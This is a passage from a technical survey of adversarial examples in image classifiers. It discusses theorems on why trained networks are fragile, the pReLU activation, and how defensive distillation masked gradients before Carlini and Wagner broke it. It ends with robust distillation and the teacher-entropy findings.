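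Daniely (2025) uses a different argument for convolutional networks in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*. On a high-dimensional sphere, nearly every point lies close to any region that covers half the surface. The first layer's random weights are equally likely to point in any direction, so a fixed input behaves like a randomly rotated one. If every activation function is odd, meaning that σ(−z) = −σ(z), as for tanh, then flipping the sign of the input flips the sign of the output. Each class therefore takes up half of the space of rotated inputs, so a typical input has a member of the other class nearby.

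For odd activations, this argument needs only the first layer to be convolutional and random. The later layers can have any width and depth, and even deliberately chosen weights, as long as the choice does not depend on the first layer. For ReLU, the theorem requires every layer except a linear output to be random and convolutional. It also requires the depth to be fixed and the number of channels in each layer to grow faster than the logarithm of the input's size.

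The conclusion is weaker in two respects. First, Daniely proves that adversarial examples exist but gives no method for finding them. Second, d in his theorem is the number of channels, meaning the values at each position of the input, not the total number of values. When an input has only a few channels, such as the three in a colour photograph, the permitted change is larger than the image itself, so the theorem is informative only for inputs with many channels.

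None of these random networks is accurate, so the theorems cannot prove that every accurate network of a given design is fragile. They do show that fragility can arise without training data and that gradient descent usually starts from a fragile network. Training would have to remove this fragility to produce a robust network, and the theorems about trained networks concern whether it does.

### How training chooses among networks that fit

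Many different settings of the weights can classify the same training set perfectly. Gradient descent reliably reaches some of these settings rather than others, even though the loss alone does not determine which. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias. Most have studied it as a possible reason why networks do well on new data, but it can also make networks less robust.

The relevant theorem, by Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020), concerns gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It applies to networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. A ReLU network with one hidden layer is an example, since doubling every weight and bias makes the output four times as large and leaves the decisions unchanged. With two classes and a logistic or exponential loss, the weights keep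 growing once the network classifies every training example correctly. Their direction, which alone determines the decisions, approaches a solution of the problem

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example,

where θ contains all the weights and biases, and yᵢ is +1 or −1 according to the class. More exactly, the direction approaches a point that meets the standard first-order conditions for a minimum, called the KKT conditions, and such a point need not be the true minimum. Put roughly, gradient flow looks for the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

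Small weights make a linear classifier more robust, because the distance from an example to the boundary is its score divided by the length of the weight vector. In a network with a hidden layer, the smallest weights can instead put the boundary very close to the data.

To see why, suppose there are 100 clusters, each tightly packed around its own centre, and the centres are vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. Fifty clusters belong to class A and fifty to class B. If the centres serve as coordinate axes, the first centre of class A has a 1 in the first coordinate and 0 in all the others.

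One network separates the classes with two ReLU units. The first adds up the 50 coordinates of class A, the second adds up the 50 coordinates of class B, and the network chooses the class with the larger total. At the first centre the totals are 1 and 0. If an attacker lowers each A coordinate by 0.01 and raises each B coordinate by 0.01, both totals become 0.5 and the point is on the boundary. The ℓ2 length of this change is √(100 × 0.01²) = 0.1.

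Another rule chooses the class of the nearest centre. The distance between any two centres is √2, so an attacker has to move halfway from the first centre to a centre of class B, a distance of about 0.71. Both rules classify the clusters perfectly, but the nearest-centre rule is seven times as robust. With K clusters, the averaging rule's boundary is 1/√K from a centre, while the nearest-centre rule's boundary stays about 0.71 away.

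Training for small weights favours the averaging rule. The averaging network can give every centre a score of 1 with squared weights that add up to about 28. A robust ReLU network can use one unit per centre, with a negative bias so that it responds only to inputs close to that centre. If the unit for centre μ computes max(0, 2μ·x − 1), it outputs 1 at its own centre and 0 at every other, and no change shorter than 0.71 makes the network choose the wrong class. But the squared weights and biases of the 100 units add up to about 447. The comparison covers only two possible networks, so it doesn't prove which network training will produce.

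### Proofs that training reaches fragile networks

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves the claim in its title for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The proof assumes that the inputs have length √d, where d is the input dimension, that they are nearly at right angles to one another, and that each class makes up at least a fixed share of the training set.

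They first constructed a robust network with a separate unit for each training example, using a negative bias as above. When the inputs are close to orthogonal, no change shorter than about √d/4 can alter this network's answer on a training example. They then proved that every network satisfying the KKT conditions is fragile. The attack direction is the sum of the class A examples minus the sum of the class B examples, as in the attack on the averaging rule. With m training examples, the change needed has length at most proportional to √(d/m).

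If m grows in proportion to d and the inputs are almost exactly orthogonal, the fragile network therefore fails under a change of constant size as d grows, while the robust one withstands changes proportional to √d. The result doesn't depend on the number of hidden units or the initial weights, as long as gradient flow fits the training data.

A single change, added to inputs of one class and subtracted from inputs of the other, fools the network on every training example. The change depends only on the training set, so it also fools every other network of this kind that gradient flow could reach from the same data. The theorem therefore shows that these adversarial examples must transfer between such networks. It does not explain transfer between networks trained on different images, which Szegedy and colleagues observed on MNIST.

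The theorem's conditions are far from those of ordinary image classification. Even with perfectly orthogonal inputs, it covers only about d/3 training examples, where d is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072, so the limit is about 1,000 examples, but the dataset has 50,000 training images, many of which resemble one another. Vardi and colleagues give a version for larger training sets, but it requires a limit on how many examples end up exactly at the minimum score of 1, and that number is hard to know in advance. In their experiments, the same kind of change fooled trained networks on almost all examples even when the training set was much larger than d.

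The theorem also covers only the training examples, whereas robustness tests usually use new ones. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed this limitation by assuming that the data form clusters. Only the cluster centres then have to be nearly orthogonal, so the training set can be arbitrarily large. They prove that gradient flow reaches a network that classifies new examples accurately but fails under input changes much smaller than √d, even though robust networks exist for the same data. The harmful change depends only on the distribution of the data, not on the particular example or network.

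This is the clearest proof that ordinary training can fail to find a robust network even when one exists within the architecture. The robust networks use the same ReLU units and single hidden layer as the fragile ones, which counts against the claim that the architecture alone produces the vulnerability. The result supports the weaker claim that a design can reliably end up fragile under ordinary training. It also shows that accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness, since the same implicit bias that makes the network accurate on new data makes it fragile.

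The theorem still needs a demanding assumption about the clusters, which limits a combination of their number, their spread and the overlap between their centres. At CIFAR-10's dimension, it allows at most nine clusters, even if the centres are exactly orthogonal and each cluster's radius is only about 1, while each centre has length 55. The constants in the proof may be stricter than necessary, and fragility may extend well beyond the cases it covers. But the proof does not apply to photographs, networks with more than one hidden layer, or training with large steps that stops after a finite time.

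### An activation function that changes what training finds

If implicit bias is responsible, a different activation function might steer training towards a robust network. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, designed one for this purpose. They call it polynomial ReLU, or pReLU. A unit with weights w computes

max(0, w·x)ᵖ / ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹,

where p is a number that the designer chooses. With p = 1 this is ordinary ReLU. For an input of length 1, the output equals the ordinary ReLU output multiplied by the cosine of the angle between x and w, raised to the power p − 1. A unit therefore responds strongly only to inputs that point in nearly the same direction as its weights. When the cosine is 0.14, which is the cosine between a class average and one of its 50 centres in the example above, choosing p = 3 cuts the response to 2% of the ReLU value.

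This means that averaging requires a large sum of squared weights. For the same 100 clusters and a network without biases, the smallest sums that give every centre a score of 1 are as follows.

| Exponent | One averaging unit per class | One unit per centre |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (ReLU) | 28 | 200 |
| p = 2 | 200 | 200 |
| p = 3 | 1,414 | 200 |

With ReLU, the averaging network has a much lower cost than a network with a unit for each centre, but with p = 3 its cost is seven times as high.

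Min and Vidal explain the change through the early stage of training. If the initial weights are very small, each unit's weights first change direction and only later grow. With ReLU, every example that activates a unit pulls on it equally hard, so a unit that adds to the class A score turns towards the average of the class A centres. With pReLU, the pull is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the example and the unit's weights, raised to the power p − 1. With p = 3, a centre whose cosine with the unit is 0.6 pulls four times as hard as one whose cosine is 0.3. The difference grows as the unit turns towards the closer centre, and the unit ends up aligned with that centre alone.

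Separate units are not enough for robustness without the higher power. If a network has one plain ReLU unit per centre and no biases, the boundary is only about 0.14 away, because an attacker can raise all 50 opposing units a little. Fifty responses of 0.02 add up to 1, whereas their cubes add up to 0.0004. Raising the responses to a power therefore suppresses small responses, as negative biases do in a robust ReLU network.

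The robustness theorem compares two classifiers that Min and Vidal constructed by hand. One averages the centres of each class, and the other has a pReLU unit for each centre. Both are accurate on clean data. With high probability, a change slightly longer than 1/√K fools the averaging classifier on a new example, while the other classifier withstands every change slightly shorter than √2/2 whenever p is at least 2. For 100 clusters, these lengths are the 0.1 and 0.71 found above. The theorem assumes that the clusters are tight or the dimension is high, so that the dimension divided by α², where α measures the spread of a cluster, is much larger than K² log K, which is about 46,000 for 100 clusters.

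Min and Vidal conjectured in their 2024 paper that training reaches these two classifiers. They proved part of the early stage, for a simplified training set that contains only the exact centres. With ReLU, a unit close to the class average stays close to it. With p of 3 or more, the class average repels units, and a unit close to a single centre stays there. The rest of the support came from simulations, in which they trained networks with 2,000 hidden units on 10 clusters in 1,000 dimensions, starting from weights of about 10⁻⁷. The trained networks closely matched the averaging classifier with p = 1 and the separate-centre classifier with p = 3. The p = 3 network was much more robust under ℓ2 PGD attacks. With 20 clusters, the ReLU network became more fragile, as expected from the 1/√K scaling, but the pReLU network did not.

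Real data do not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so Min and Vidal tested whether pReLU would help anyway. They trained networks with 500 hidden units to tell whether an MNIST digit is odd or even, which makes each digit a natural cluster within its class. They then repeated the experiment with the ordinary task of naming the digit. To attack the networks they used APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD that Croce and Hein included in AutoAttack, and they also tested different norms. For the digit task, the accuracies averaged over five runs were:

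| Test | ReLU (p = 1) | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 98.1% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| ℓ∞ budget 0.05 | 51.2% | 84.4% | 89.2% | 91.3% |
| ℓ∞ budget 0.1 | 4.0% | 34.6% | 52.2% | 63.7% |
| ℓ2 budget 1 | 30.1% | 64.0% | 72.6% | 77.5% |
| ℓ2 budget 2 | 0.7% | 10.1% | 16.5% | 23.9% |

Changing the activation function, without training on adversarial examples, raised measured robust accuracy from 4% to 64% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 and barely reduced accuracy on clean images. This is a large effect, but the best network still failed on more than a third of the images, and the budget was less than half of the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used on the same digits.

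The measured gain might also overstate the real one. A pReLU unit with a weak response has an even weaker gradient. At a response of 0.1 with p = 4, and weights of length 1, the derivative is 0.004, compared with 1 for ReLU. An attack that follows gradients can therefore miss a larger change to the input that might strengthen a dormant unit enough to change the answer. The theorem rules out nearby adversarial examples in the idealised cluster problem, but there is no such guarantee for MNIST, where the attack used, APGD, relies on gradients. An attack that needs no gradients, or one that substitutes ordinary ReLU derivatives when computing them, would better test how much of the improvement is real.

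The explanation is also less secure on real data, where the experiments support the usefulness of pReLU more than the proposed mechanism. Min and Vidal started their MNIST experiments from weights of ordinary size and trained with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, so the theory's assumptions of small initial weights and gradient flow did not hold. The hidden units did not learn individual digits, but their responses varied in more independent directions than with ReLU, and Min and Vidal conjecture that this is why robustness improved.

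Min and Vidal also tested pReLU networks on photographs from Caltech256, which has 256 object classes. They grouped the classes arbitrarily into ten larger ones, so that each again contained many clusters, and trained a pReLU network on features from a pretrained ResNet-152 whose weights they kept fixed. Accuracy and robustness both rose with p. However, they changed only the classifier on top of the ResNet, so the result does not show that pReLU can protect a deep network from changes to the pixels.

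Larger values of p also make training harder. As p grows, a unit's response and its gradient both fall towards zero unless the input is almost perfectly aligned with the unit's weights. At a cosine of 0.5, p = 10 leaves 0.2% of the ReLU response. De Alfaro's distance-based units were hard to train for a similar reason. The inputs also need careful scaling, because the response grows as the p-th power of an input's length. Min and Vidal normalised their data for this reason.

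### How large a network a smooth fit needs

A network's size also limits its robustness. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. If a network fits its training labels and has a small Lipschitz constant, small changes to the training examples cannot move its output far enough to cause an error. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved that when a network with P parameters fits n training examples in d dimensions, its Lipschitz constant is at least of the order of √(nd/P), ignoring logarithmic factors. Keeping the constant small therefore takes about nd parameters, whereas about n can be enough just to fit the labels.

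For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, nd is about 154 million, but the theorem does not establish this as a threshold for the dataset. It leaves out constant factors and requires noisy labels that the network fits more closely than the noise should allow. It also requires inputs spread through all d dimensions, while real images vary in far fewer. In general, the theorem implies that a network can be large enough to classify its training set perfectly but too small to do so smoothly, whatever activation function it uses.

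A large enough network can fit its training data smoothly, but training may not produce that fit. Frei and colleagues proved their result for any number of hidden units, so in their setting gradient flow converges to a fragile solution even when the network has far more parameters than a robust fit needs. Adding units alone cannot solve the problem there, because the averaging solution is available at every width.

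## Distillation as a defence, and as a way to copy robustness

If ordinary training produces fragile networks even when the same architecture also permits robust ones, a different training procedure might produce a robust one. Defensive distillation was an early attempt at such a procedure that needs no adversarial examples. It failed, but a related method can copy robustness from one network to another.

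### Temperature and soft labels

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced distillation in 2015 as a way to compress a large teacher network into a small student that can run on devices such as phones. The student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each class, which are called soft labels. An ordinary label identifies a handwritten digit only as a 7, while a soft label might give it a probability of 0.6 of being a 7 and 0.4 of being a 1, from which the student can learn that 7s and 1s can look alike.

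A well-trained network usually puts almost all the probability on one class, so its outputs add little to the plain label. Distillation softens them by dividing the logits z by a temperature T before applying the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

With T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. Suppose a two-class network produces logits of 5 and 0. The probabilities are 0.993 and 0.007 at T = 1, 0.73 and 0.27 at T = 5, and 0.51 and 0.49 at T = 100. The first class has the higher probability at every temperature, so T changes the network's confidence but not its prediction. The student trains at the same high temperature that softened the teacher's outputs, then runs at T = 1.

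### How defensive distillation works

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, used distillation for security instead of compression. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the teacher on the ordinary labels with the softmax at a high temperature, such as 20 or 100.
2. Run the teacher on the training images at that temperature and record its probabilities.
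3. Train a new network of the same design on those probabilities, still at that temperature.
4. Set T back to 1 and use the new network.

They expected the distilled network to be a smoother function, whose output changes less when the input changes slightly. One reason was that soft labels should keep the network from fitting individual images too tightly. Hard labels make it overconfident by pushing the probability of every class but the correct one to zero, even for an 8 that shares part of its shape with a 3.

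Their other reason came from the softmax formula. With two classes and a gap g between the logits, the probability p of the first class changes with an input value x at the rate

dp/dx = p(1 − p)/T × dg/dx

Papernot and colleagues argued that a higher temperature makes this rate smaller if the logits stay the same, but it can also make the rate larger. When g = 5, raising T from 1 to 5 makes p(1 − p)/T about six times larger, because it moves p away from 1, where the softmax is nearly flat. The logits also change, since a network that trains at a high temperature can produce larger ones to compensate. The last step then returns T to 1 before anyone uses the network. Papernot and colleagues thought the smoothness would survive in the weights, but said this needed further formal analysis.

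They also noted that a perfectly trained student would reproduce the teacher's outputs. Any gain over the teacher would therefore have to come from the student's failure to copy it exactly.

### The first results

Their main test used the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few pixels by a large amount. The attack uses gradients to find the pixels that most favour a chosen wrong class, and it stopped once it had changed 112 input values. Papernot and colleagues took 100 test images from each dataset and tried to turn each image into all nine wrong classes. The attack's success rate fell steeply as the temperature rose:

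| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distillation at T = 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on clean images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points at any temperature. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) added a test with FGSM on MNIST at ε = 0.3. The attack's success rate fell from 88.03% to less than 1.5% at T = 100.

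Two other measurements were warning signs, though they looked like further support. The average size of the gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images on the ordinary network, and for 7,908 of them on the network distilled at T = 100. Such numbers are close to the smallest that Papernot and colleagues' 32-bit arithmetic could store, but they read them as smoothness. They also reported that the share of MNIST pixels an attacker had to change rose from 1.55% to 14.08%. Since the attack stopped at 112 of the 784 pixels, or 14.3%, the higher figure may mostly reflect attempts that reached that limit.

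Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that other attacks might still work, but argued that the defence would not start an arms race because the existing attacks were approximately optimal for any model.

### Why the gradients vanished

A two-class network shows what happened. Let g be the correct logit minus the wrong one, so the network answers correctly when g is above zero. With an ordinary softmax, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to g is −(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. If g = 5, then 1 − p is about 0.0067, which is small but still large enough for a gradient-based attack to use.

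If the network is instead trained at T = 100, the softmax receives g/100, so the network has to produce a gap of 500 to reach the same probability. When the defence sets T back to 1, the gap stays at 500, and 1 − p becomes about 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸. The smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero, and the attacker gets a gradient of zero for every pixel.

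Inflating the logits does not move the adversarial examples further away. Suppose that an ordinary network's logit gap starts at 5 and, in the most harmful direction, shrinks by 1 per unit of ℓ2 distance, so the attacker reaches the decision boundary after 5 units. In the inflated network, the gap starts at 500 and shrinks by 100 per unit, so the boundary is still 5 units away. Dividing the logits by 100 restores the gradient without changing any predictions.

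Real networks behaved much like this. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) summed the absolute values of the logits that MNIST networks produced. The sum averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100.

An attacker can also run JSMA on the logits, which avoids the vanishing softmax gradient, but this version failed too. It gives a change of 10 the same weight in any logit, although raising a logit from −100 to −90 leaves that class's probability at practically zero. Larger logits make these irrelevant changes larger, so the attack rejects pixels that would have helped.

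### How the defence broke

Carlini and Wagner modified JSMA to correct for the size of the logits. Against a network distilled at T = 100, the modified attack produced the chosen wrong digit for 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. They cautioned that the comparison was not entirely fair, because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks. Still, the results give no sign that distillation made the network harder to fool.

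Their second paper that year, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), introduced stronger attacks for three measures of distance: the number of changed pixels, the ℓ2 norm and the ℓ∞ norm. All three attacks succeeded on every image, with or without distillation. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a wrong class chosen at random, the average change that they needed was:

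| Dataset and measure | Ordinary network | Distilled at T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pixels changed | 16 | 19 |
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, pixels changed | 13 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. This fits the MNIST results well, but on CIFAR-10 the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances rose by about 80%. Part of the increase could be a real gain in robustness, or the attacks could have been a little worse at finding the nearest adversarial example on the distilled network. Either way, an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.023 is about 6 steps out of 255, less than the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8.

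They also repeated the temperature experiment on MNIST, training networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA again failed more often as the temperature rose. But the average distance to the adversarial examples found by their own ℓ2 attack had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05), so raising the temperature made JSMA less effective without changing the networks' robustness.

Carlini and Wagner also attacked a distilled network without using its gradients, by making adversarial examples against an ordinary network and trying them on the distilled one. Examples that only just fooled the ordinary network often did not transfer, but practically all of them transferred when the ordinary network scored the wrong class higher by a wide enough margin. The margin had to be about twice as wide as for transfer between two ordinary networks, so distillation made transfer somewhat harder.

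By the arithmetic above, dividing the logits by T should make FGSM work again, but Carlini and Wagner reported that the defence still resisted it and that they could not explain why. The resistance may be specific to single-step attacks, and it does not help the defender, because other attacks find adversarial examples for the same images.

### Targeted and untargeted attacks

*Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (Katzir and Elovici, 2019) showed that simple attacks were enough to break the defence. An untargeted attack, such as ordinary FGSM, raises the loss for the correct class and succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack lowers the loss for one chosen wrong class.

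The difference matters because the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to logit i is pᵢ − yᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for the class used in the loss and 0 for the others. A distilled network gives the correct class a probability of almost exactly 1. In an untargeted attack, the derivative at the correct logit is about 1 − 1 = 0. In a targeted attack, the derivative at the target's logit is about 0 − 1 = −1, which is close to the largest magnitude the formula allows. In experiments with two MNIST digits and T = 30, FGSM mostly failed against the distilled network, but a targeted version of the same single-step method succeeded.

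Katzir and Elovici concluded that defensive distillation is highly effective against untargeted attacks and unsuitable against targeted ones. The claim about untargeted attacks is misleading. With only two digits there is only one wrong answer, so the two attacks have the same goal. Both also move every pixel in the direction that reduces the gap g, so their images should differ only because of rounding. With more classes, any successful targeted attack still satisfies an attacker who would accept any wrong answer.

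Carlini and Wagner had found that older targeted attacks failed as well. Differences in software probably explain the disagreement. If a program first computes the target class's probability, it will round it to zero and lose the gradient. Using pᵢ − yᵢ directly avoids this. Katzir and Elovici give a similar explanation for why JSMA, another targeted attack, fails. It relies partly on reducing the probability of the correct class.

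They also trained a single network on ordinary labels at a high temperature T, with no teacher or soft labels, and set T to 1 after training. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this network matched defensive distillation in accuracy and resistance to attack. The apparent protection therefore came from the change in temperature, and the knowledge in the teacher's probabilities had no visible effect.

Katzir and Elovici went further and argued that any defence that blocks targeted attacks also destroys the network's ability to learn, because both depend on the same gradients. This is true of defences that remove the gradient. But the formula pᵢ − yᵢ gives only the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. The amount an attacker must change the image also depends on how sensitive the logits are to the pixels, and adversarial training can reduce that sensitivity while the network still learns.

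### The revised defence

Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, accepted that attackers could evade the original method and that gradient masking was one of the reasons. Their new version keeps the temperature at 1 throughout. To measure the teacher's uncertainty about a training image, it runs the image through the teacher about 20 times, randomly switching off some of the network's units each time. Logits that vary a lot between runs indicate high uncertainty.

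The student has one extra output, an outlier class for suspicious inputs. If σ(x) is the teacher's uncertainty about image x and σₘₐₓ is the largest uncertainty in the training set, the student's label gives

- the outlier class a probability of α·σ(x)/σₘₐₓ
- the correct class the rest.

Papernot and McDaniel set α to 0.9 and added a loss term meant to help against very small changes. Their method always gives the other real classes a probability of zero, so it drops the information about similar classes that had motivated the original method.

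On MNIST, the new student classified 97.28% of clean images correctly, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network, and labelled fewer than 1% of them as outliers. An adversarial example counted as a failure only if the student gave it a wrong digit. The student correctly classified or flagged as outliers a large share of the FGSM-type and JSMA examples with an ℓ2 change below 4. An optimisation attack based on Carlini and Wagner's still succeeded at some settings.

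Adversarial examples made on other networks fooled the student about as often as examples made on the student itself. Papernot and McDaniel took this as a sign that the new defence does not mask gradients, since masking typically makes direct attacks weaker than transferred ones. The check is reasonable, but they called their evaluation preliminary and used only MNIST.

### Copying a robust teacher

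All of these defences start from a teacher that is itself vulnerable to attack. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) instead used a teacher that had already gone through adversarial training. Their main student was MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones. They measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 steps of PGD at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255.

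As a baseline, Goldblum and colleagues distilled an ordinary ResNet-18, which had 94.75% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. Its students also had 0.0% robust accuracy, even though the distillation temperature was 30. The lack of gradient masking makes sense if they applied the temperature only while the student copied the teacher, as their description suggests. A teacher trained at T = 1 has logits of ordinary size, so training a student to match them shouldn't inflate the student's logits.

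The result was very different when the teacher was an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with a robust accuracy of 44.46%. The students learned most of this robustness from the teacher's outputs on clean images alone. A MobileNetV2 student reached 38.21%, and a ResNet-18 student reached 40.13%. Distillation also took less time than adversarial training. Distilling a large teacher into MobileNetV2 on clean images took about 5 hours on one graphics card, while training MobileNetV2 adversarially took 41 hours.

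Adding a small amount of ordinary training on the true labels made the student more accurate but much less robust, even though its architecture stayed the same. When the loss gave the true labels a weight of 1% and the teacher's outputs 99%, the student's robust accuracy fell from 38.21% to 28.36%. At 5%, it fell to 9.65%, while clean accuracy rose from 76.86% to 91.58%.

Larger teachers also transferred less robustness. A wide residual network (WideResNet) teacher had a robust accuracy of 45.75%, slightly higher than the ResNet-18 teacher's, but its MobileNetV2 student reached only 5.46%. The student's clean accuracy was 92.49%, well above the teacher's 84.41%, so the student cannot have copied the teacher closely. One possible explanation is that the teacher was so confident on the training images that its soft labels were almost the same as plain labels.

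Goldblum and colleagues therefore combined distillation with adversarial training, in a method called adversarially robust distillation (ARD). Let S and R be the output probabilities of the student and the robust teacher, both at temperature T. The student's training minimises the average of

α·T²·KL(S(x + δ), R(x)) + (1 − α)·CE(S(x), y)

where y is the true label, CE is the cross-entropy, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The factor T² makes up for the smaller gradients that a high temperature produces. As in ordinary adversarial training, PGD finds the change δ afresh for the current student. The teacher receives the clean image and the student receives the attacked one, so the student has to give the teacher's clean answer throughout the region around each image. In most of the experiments α was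 1, which removes the second term.

### Does distillation create robustness?

Goldblum and colleagues trained MobileNetV2 in enough different ways to separate the effect of the teacher from the effect of adversarial examples:

| Teacher | Adversarial examples in the student's training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | No | 93.53% | 0.0% |
| Robust ResNet-18 | No | 76.86% | 38.21% |
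| None | Yes | 80.50% | 46.90% |
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | Yes | 84.18% | 44.61% |
| Robust ResNet-18 | Yes | 79.47% | 50.22% |

Every robust student in the table either was adversarially trained or had an adversarially trained teacher. Distillation from an ordinary teacher added nothing to robust accuracy by itself, and combining it with adversarial training worked slightly worse than adversarial training alone. A robust teacher added about 3 percentage points. Distillation therefore mostly passes on or improves robustness that adversarial training created.

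A ResNet-18 student trained with ARD reached a robust accuracy of 51.21%, although its teacher, also a ResNet-18, reached only 44.46%. The gain cannot come from a better architecture, or from copying alone, because a perfect copy would be no better than its teacher.

The table also bears on the claim that architecture alone produces the vulnerability. The same small network's robust accuracy ranges from 0.0% to 50.22% depending only on how it was trained. The 50.22% is an upper bound, since a stronger attack could lower it, but attack strength is unlikely to explain the difference. Running PGD for 1,000 steps lowered a similar ARD student's robust accuracy only from 50.42% to 49.98%.

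### Why stronger teachers can produce weaker students

Other robust networks besides the WideResNet have also been poor teachers. Zi and colleagues reported in 2021 that students stop improving once their teachers become robust enough, and later work found that very strong teachers can make students worse. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) tested many publicly available robust networks as teachers and found that those more robust under AutoAttack tended to produce less robust students.

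The failure is robust overfitting. During adversarial training, robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising, but on test images it peaks partway through and then declines. Some teachers prevent this decline and others make it worse. In one of Lee and Chung's experiments, a network overfitted less when taught by an earlier version of itself, saved when its robust test accuracy peaked, but more when taught by the version saved at the end of training.

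They traced the problem to training images that the student cannot learn to classify robustly. To find these images, they trained 60 networks of each design on CIFAR-10, using ten random starting points for each of six methods: two kinds of adversarial training, and distillation from each of four teachers. With every network evaluated at its peak, all 60 MobileNetV2 networks got the same 8,979 of the 50,000 training images wrong, compared with 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for the largest WideResNet. This supports the claim that architecture affects the degree of robustness, since larger networks can learn more of the same images robustly.

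A strong teacher may classify such an image confidently by using a feature that the student cannot represent. With two classes, the derivative of the student's loss with respect to its logit is p − q, where p is the student's probability for the correct class and q is the teacher's. A student that can find no usable feature has p = 0.5. If q is close to 1, the derivative is about −0.5, and training keeps pushing the student to raise p, which it can do only by memorising the random detail of that particular image. An attacker can then exploit the student's response to this detail on other images. If the teacher is also unsure and q = 0.5, the derivative is zero and training does not push the student to memorise the detail.

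Lee and Chung proved that this happens in an idealised network with one hidden layer. With a confident teacher, the student learns the useful feature, but its robust test error stays at about one half or more. With an unsure teacher, the error approaches zero. They assume that the student can't respond to the second feature, and they measure the error only on images that contain the first. The input dimension must also be at least roughly the square of the number of training images. For 50,000 images that would be about 2.5 billion, compared with 3,072 for CIFAR-10.

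Lee and Chung's experiments on photographs provide better support. They built CIFAR-10 training sets from images that ResNet-18 can learn robustly, then replaced up to 20% of them with images that it cannot. As the share of these replacements grew, robust test accuracy fell under ordinary adversarial training and with a confident teacher, but remained stable with an unsure teacher.

They then compared two teachers using five versions of robust distillation, including ARD. They measured each teacher's uncertainty by the entropy of its probabilities on the hard images, which is zero when one class has all the probability and about 2.3 when ten classes share it equally. The averages over the five methods were:

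| Measure | Confident teacher | Unsure teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's entropy on the hard images | 0.059 | 1.882 |
| Student's clean accuracy | 84.33% | 85.10% |
| Student's accuracy under 20-step PGD | 42.46% | 54.97% |
| Student's accuracy under AutoAttack | 40.68% | 50.59% |
| Student's fall from its peak robust accuracy | 7.23 points | 0.53 points |

The choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of method. The best method reached 43.91% under AutoAttack with the confident teacher, while the worst reached 48.66% with the unsure teacher. If both students stopped training at their peak, the gap under PGD would shrink by a little over half, assuming that the last row uses a similar attack. The two teachers also differ in architecture and training data, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of uncertainty. However, entropy also predicted the students' robustness across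 the wider collection of teachers.

These findings partly support the original argument for soft labels. Papernot and colleagues thought that hard labels force a network to be overconfident about ambiguous images, and Lee and Chung found that such confidence does harm robustness. But the soft labels that help come from robust teachers, and they help students that are already being trained on adversarial examples.

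## Activation functions and network designs that hid their gradients

Defensive distillation left the adversarial examples roughly where they were but made the gradients vanish. Changing the network itself can do the same. Some researchers hid the gradient by accident while trying to make networks less linear, and others did it on purpose.

### Saturated networks

Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed adversarial examples on units that add up many small changes. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, pointed out that brain neurons do this much less. A neuron receives signals along branching fibres called dendrites, whose electrical properties let only tens to hundreds of inputs add up linearly. Many parts of the dendrites are far below or far above their switching threshold, so a small change in the input barely affects them.

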